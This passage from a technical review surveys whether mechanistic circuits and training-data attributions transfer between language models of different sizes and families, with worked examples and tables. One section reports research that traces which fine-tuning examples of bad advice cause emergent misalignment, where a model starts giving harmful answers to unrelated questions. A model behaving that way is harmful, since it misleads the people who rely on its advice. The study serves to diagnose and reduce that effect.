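Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges, so two random circuits would have an index of about 0.03 (0.05 ÷ 1.95). The overlap was far above chance, but it was nearly the same whether both circuits in a pair worked or only one did.

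Some failures were large. In one task, the model is given a list of objects and their boxes and must name what a particular box contains. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If a researcher had asked one model about first objects and another about eighth objects, the prompts alone could have caused the difference between their circuits.

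Repeating the search on similar prompts also changes the circuit. In all five models tested in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on different groups of inputs overlapped about as much as circuits found on repeated samples from the same group. Much of the apparent difference between groups was therefore noise from the search.

But circuits for unrelated tasks can look alike. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models on six tasks, including addition and science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples.

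When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With individual neurons, coverage fell to 3.9% and the difference in accuracy loss rose to 29.4 points. Sparse-autoencoder features gave results similar to neurons in the one model tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were feed-forward blocks, which may perform general computation that any task needs.

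The attribution method affected circuit overlap more than the task did. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 when Li and Subramani used EAP-IG for both. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and a relevance-propagation method had an index of 0.23. Hanna and colleagues also used EAP-IG and found a median index of 0.11 between tasks, but they compared edges in much smaller circuits. Overlap figures are therefore not comparable between studies that use different units or circuit sizes.

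A fair comparison of circuits between models needs a baseline from each model, measured with the same method, units and circuit size. If two models' circuits for a task differ no more than circuits from repeated samples within one model, the comparison gives no evidence of a real difference. If the two models' circuits are no more alike than circuits for unrelated tasks, the similarity may reflect only general-purpose components.

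High faithfulness in both models doesn't show whether they use the same algorithm. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mix of addition and box questions. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, even though it combined two mechanisms. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions.

### Predicting a circuit from a smaller model

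In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid a full circuit search in a larger model. They scored the heads and feed-forward blocks of a small model from the same family, then trained a matrix to convert those scores into ones for the larger model. Training the matrix required clean and corrupted runs of the larger model, but not its circuit.

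They measured success by the average faithfulness over circuits of all sizes. Random scores get about 0.25 on this measure because, as Arora and colleagues note, faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit includes the whole model. Shao and colleagues calculate recovery without subtracting that baseline, so they report 28% to 33% recovery for Qwen models that barely beat random scores. The last column of the table shows recovery with the baseline subtracted. The results are for multiple-choice questions and use the best of up to three training settings.

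| Models | Converted scores | Scores computed on the larger model | Share of gain over random recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | About 100% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Recovery in the first row is full partly because the reference is weak, as direct scoring reached only 0.47 on the 3B model. Matching components by relative depth, with no training, did no better than random scores on any of the six tasks. Shao and colleagues did not test transfer between families.

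### The cost of repeating the work

The compute needed to find a circuit in a new model depends mostly on the method and the size of the units. The models in Li and Subramani's main comparison have 234 to 1,188 heads and feed-forward blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Patching every neuron separately would take up to 350,208 forward passes for one pair of prompts, while basic edge attribution patching takes three passes regardless of the number of edges.

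Memory also limits circuit finding. Hanna and colleagues wrote in 2025 that circuit-finding techniques could handle models of at most 2 to 8 billion parameters. Uddin and colleagues have since reported circuits for a 70-billion-parameter model. This took 320 GB of memory and 28.4 hours, compared with 4 GB and 3 minutes for a model with about 100 million parameters. Another of their tables lists 28,400 seconds, or about 8 hours, for the largest model, so these figures are rough at best. They also trained a new set of transcoders for each model, on 100 million tokens of text.

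Learned methods also have to be retrained for each new model. Arora and colleagues' method reached 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, against 1.95 for the runner-up, but it learns its scores for one fixed model. Within that model, it learns a single ranking that works for every circuit size, while two older methods train separately for each size and need about 50 times as much compute.

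A team that moves to another open-weight model can start by looking for the kinds of heads it already knows, but it may have to rewrite some prompts. For instance, Rai and colleagues used only numbers that were single tokens, and a new model may split those numbers into several tokens.

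## Does training-data attribution carry over between models?

A training-data attribution is more likely to carry over between models than a circuit is, because two models can share training examples but not attention heads. Changing the whole training dataset often affects small and large models similarly. The effects of single examples vary much more from model to model, so a team that needs those effects should compute them on the target model.

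### Retraining without an example

Ideally, researchers would score each training example by training the model again without it and measuring how the output changes.

Suppose a simple model learns from three past flood claims, which cost $1,000, $2,000 and $6,000, and predicts that the next will cost their mean, $3,000. A second model learns from the same claims but predicts their median, $2,000. The table shows how each prediction changes when the developer leaves out one claim.

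| Claim left out | Change in the mean | Change in the median |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +$1,000 | +$2,000 |
| $2,000 | +$500 | +$1,500 |
| $6,000 | −$1,500 | −$500 |

The $6,000 claim has the largest effect on the first model and the smallest on the second, although both models learned from the same data. An attribution therefore depends on how a model learns as well as on its training data. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) accordingly defines attribution for a fixed learning algorithm, including the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the learning-rate schedule (how large the updates are at each stage).

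### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without retraining. Let L(z) be the model's loss on training example z, and let f be the output to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, derive the change in f when training gives z slightly more weight:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

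The training gradient ∇L(z) gives, for each of the model's weights, the rate at which the loss on z changes with that weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of H, with the minus sign, gives the shift in the weights that z would cause. The shift is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving the weights that way would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The test gradient ∇f then converts the shift into a change in the output.

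The model that predicts the mean has a single parameter, its prediction, which is 3 in thousands of dollars. Its loss on a claim is half the squared difference between the claim and the prediction. For the $6,000 claim, the training gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, while H and the test gradient are both 1, so the influence is 3. Leaving out one of three examples removes a third of the total weight, so the estimated change is −3 ÷ 3 = −1, or a fall of $1,000, compared with the true fall of $1,500. With thousands of examples this error would almost disappear, but the formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, and developers of large models usually stop earlier.

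Gradients and the Hessian are specific to one model's weights. A model with 7 billion weights has gradients with 7 billion entries, so its Hessian can't be combined with the gradients of a model with 14 billion. Even in two models of the same size, the same entry refers to unrelated weights. A team can compare only the final result, one number per training example, and has to compute it on each model first.

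The Hessian of a 7-billion-weight model would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers either approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC, or leave it out. TracIn, for example, multiplies the training gradient directly by the test gradient at several points during training and adds up the results.

These scores don't always predict what happens after retraining, even in the model that produced them. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC on four open models to find the fine-tuning examples that most encouraged or discouraged declining unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the models' behaviour much more, so EK-FAC had found examples that mattered. But the formula describes a small change in an example's weight, which is a different intervention from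 rewriting it.

### Training on random subsets

An alternative method begins with actual retraining. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, describe the procedure. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each one and record its loss on a test question. They then use LASSO to fit a linear function that predicts the loss from the examples in the subset:

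predicted loss = sum of τ(i) over the examples i in the subset.

The coefficient τ(i) is the attribution of example i. ContextCite, described earlier, computes attributions for sentences in a prompt in the same way, but it only has to run a model once for each subset. Computing them for training examples requires training a model on each subset. Researchers therefore usually estimate the coefficients with TRAK, which treats a trained model's output as a linear function of its weights and compresses the gradients with random projections.

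To test the coefficients, researchers train models on new random subsets and compute the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. The test also works for coefficients from a different model, so it can directly measure transfer.

### From small models to large ones

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether small models, which take less compute to train, could show how training data affects large ones. They trained language models with about 40 million to 760 million parameters, using a separate model for each combination of size and dataset. Six of the ten datasets came from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles, and selection methods picked the other four. One of those four consisted of the texts predicted to hurt performance most.

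The researchers measured every model's loss on six test sets, including web text, story completion and question answering. For each test set, they correlated the small models' ten losses with the largest models' ten. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated closely with those of the largest models on most test sets, although the small models were trained with 175 times less compute. (The paper's appendix describes the small models in the same chart as having 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute, so the exact gap is unclear.) The losses of the smallest models, trained with 370 times less compute, still correlated well with those of the largest on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

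The small models were informative even on tasks they did poorly. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, some did no better than chance, yet their losses rose and fell with those of the largest models. Loss can improve before accuracy does. If the probability of the right option goes from 0.10 to 0.20, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61, even if the model still prefers a wrong option.

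Each of these correlations is computed from only ten points, which the paper plots without listing their values. One or two datasets that are bad for models of every size could make a correlation high even if results for the rest differed between models.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself on image classifiers, which take less compute to train. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the largest classifier's own attributions had a linear datamodeling score of 0.21. Attributions from smaller classifiers scored at least 0.19 on the same test, even when the classifier was 1,000 times smaller. The smaller classifiers' attributions were therefore almost as good, but 0.21 is itself a low score. The researchers blame the limits of current methods and the randomness of training.

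They also used attributions to choose training data for a language model. They computed TRAK scores for 80 million texts with proxy models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, then trained a new 760-million-parameter model on the texts that scored best for a given test set. Selections from all three proxies led to much higher accuracy than random selections. The advantage began to shrink when the proxy had trained with about a quarter of the large model's compute. That roughly fourfold gap is far smaller than the 175-fold gap across which whole datasets had similar effects.

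Training the 125-million-parameter model took 34 times less compute than training the largest model, but the whole attribution took only about six times less with it, because most of the compute goes into calculating and compressing the gradients for all 80 million texts.

### Why whole datasets agree better than single examples

These language-model results are the strongest evidence that any kind of attribution carries over. It probably did so here because the small and large models learned from the same data. A dataset's contents limit what any model can learn from it, so a model trained only on scientific articles is likely to be bad at completing stories, whatever its size. The models also had similar architectures and followed the same rule for how much text to train on.

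Agreement about datasets can coexist with strong disagreement about single examples. Suppose an example's effect has two parts. One part is common to everything from the same source and is identical in both models. The other is peculiar to the example and the model. If the common part has a variance of 1 and the peculiar part a variance of 4, the two models' effects for single examples have a correlation of

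1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2.

Averaging over 100 examples from each source divides the peculiar variance by 100, and the correlation between the averages becomes

1 ÷ (1 + 0.04) = 0.96.

Each dataset in the study contained far more than 100 texts, so the effects of whole datasets could agree closely between models even if the effects of individual texts hardly agreed.

The study also doesn't cover target models trained on different data from the source model. If an example isn't in the target's training data, removing it can't affect the target, however high its score in the source model. The insurance team can't rule this out for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

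### A direct test on single examples

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, compared attribution scores for single training examples between models. They used three datasets, each with 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers looked for the examples most responsible for this effect in eleven models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. They scored each example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and a gradient that contrasts the model's harmful answers with its harmless ones.

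For the car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For the other two datasets, some correlations were negative. When the same model was trained again with a different random seed, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Chance variation therefore limits how well any two models can agree, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Dividing by 0.8 to correct for it raises the car advice range only to about 0.4 to 0.75.

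Since nobody knew the true effect of each example, Paulo and colleagues also retrained the models on filtered data, with 12 runs for each filter to average out random variation. OLMo 3 7B gave harmful answers about 45% of the time after training on all the career advice. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence on OLMo lowered this to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Filtering with scores from Qwen and Llama models usually produced a smaller gap than filtering with OLMo's own scores. When Qwen3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B was the target, scores from other models also usually produced a smaller gap than the target's own. Transferred scores were still somewhat useful, but taking them from a model in the same family gave no clear advantage.

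All the examples in these datasets were bad advice, so there were no large differences between groups of examples that could affect the models similarly. When Paulo and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of good advice, using WildGuard, a safety classifier that takes no account of the target model, could change the rate of harmful answers roughly as much as using the influence scores. WildGuard did much worse on bad advice alone. This suggests that coarse differences between examples affect many models similarly, while the effects of finer differences depend on the model. But these models also started from different pretrained weights, unlike those of Khaddaj and colleagues, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

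### When a proxy matches the loss but not the influence

A small model can have a similar loss to a large one and still give different influence scores. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) show this by compressing a small network through simplifying its weight matrices. Under mild compression, the loss stayed fairly stable, but the rank correlation between the compressed network's influence scores and the original's fell much faster. Input attributions can similarly differ between models that give the same answer.

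One remedy is to build the proxy from the target model itself. The method compresses the target's weights while preserving the directions most important for influence, then trains the smaller model to match the target's gradients and outputs. For Qwen3-4B, a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy built this way selected better fine-tuning data than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B did. Each target needs its own proxy, so a team that switches to a new model still has to start again.

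*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) finds that a slight change in a small model's learning rate can change which of two datasets appears better. Before training the large model, a team that uses small models to choose data should therefore check that its choice stays the same when the learning rate changes.

### Agreement between methods is not agreement between models

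*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven base models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families separately on five datasets. Four of the methods use gradients, three use the model's internal states, two use a separate text-embedding model, and three count the words two texts share.

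Different kinds of attribution method showed little agreement. The rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind.

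This pattern was stable across base models. For each fine-tuned model, Schoenegger and Roth arranged the methods in a tree that joins the most similar ones first, and then correlated the trees. When they built the trees from rank correlations, the average correlation between different base models' trees ranged from 0.74 on mathematics to 0.95 on reading comprehension. Some of that stability comes from the design. The embedding and word-count methods don't use the fine-tuned model, so ten of the 66 pairs of methods would agree to the same extent for any model, apart from differences in the sample of texts.

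A pattern can be stable across models even when the scores themselves differ. Suppose two methods rank four training examples, A to D, in two models.

| | Ranking by method 1 | Ranking by method 2 | Rank correlation between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C | 0.8 |
| Second model | D, C, B, A | D, C, A, B | 0.8 |

The methods agree with each other equally well in both models, but method 1 ranks the examples in the opposite order in the second model, a correlation of −1. Schoenegger and Roth measured the kind of agreement shown in the last column and did not compare scores between models.

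To compare two models, a team has to apply the same attribution method to both and correlate the scores for the same training examples. It should also retrain one model with a different random seed, because otherwise it can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to chance.
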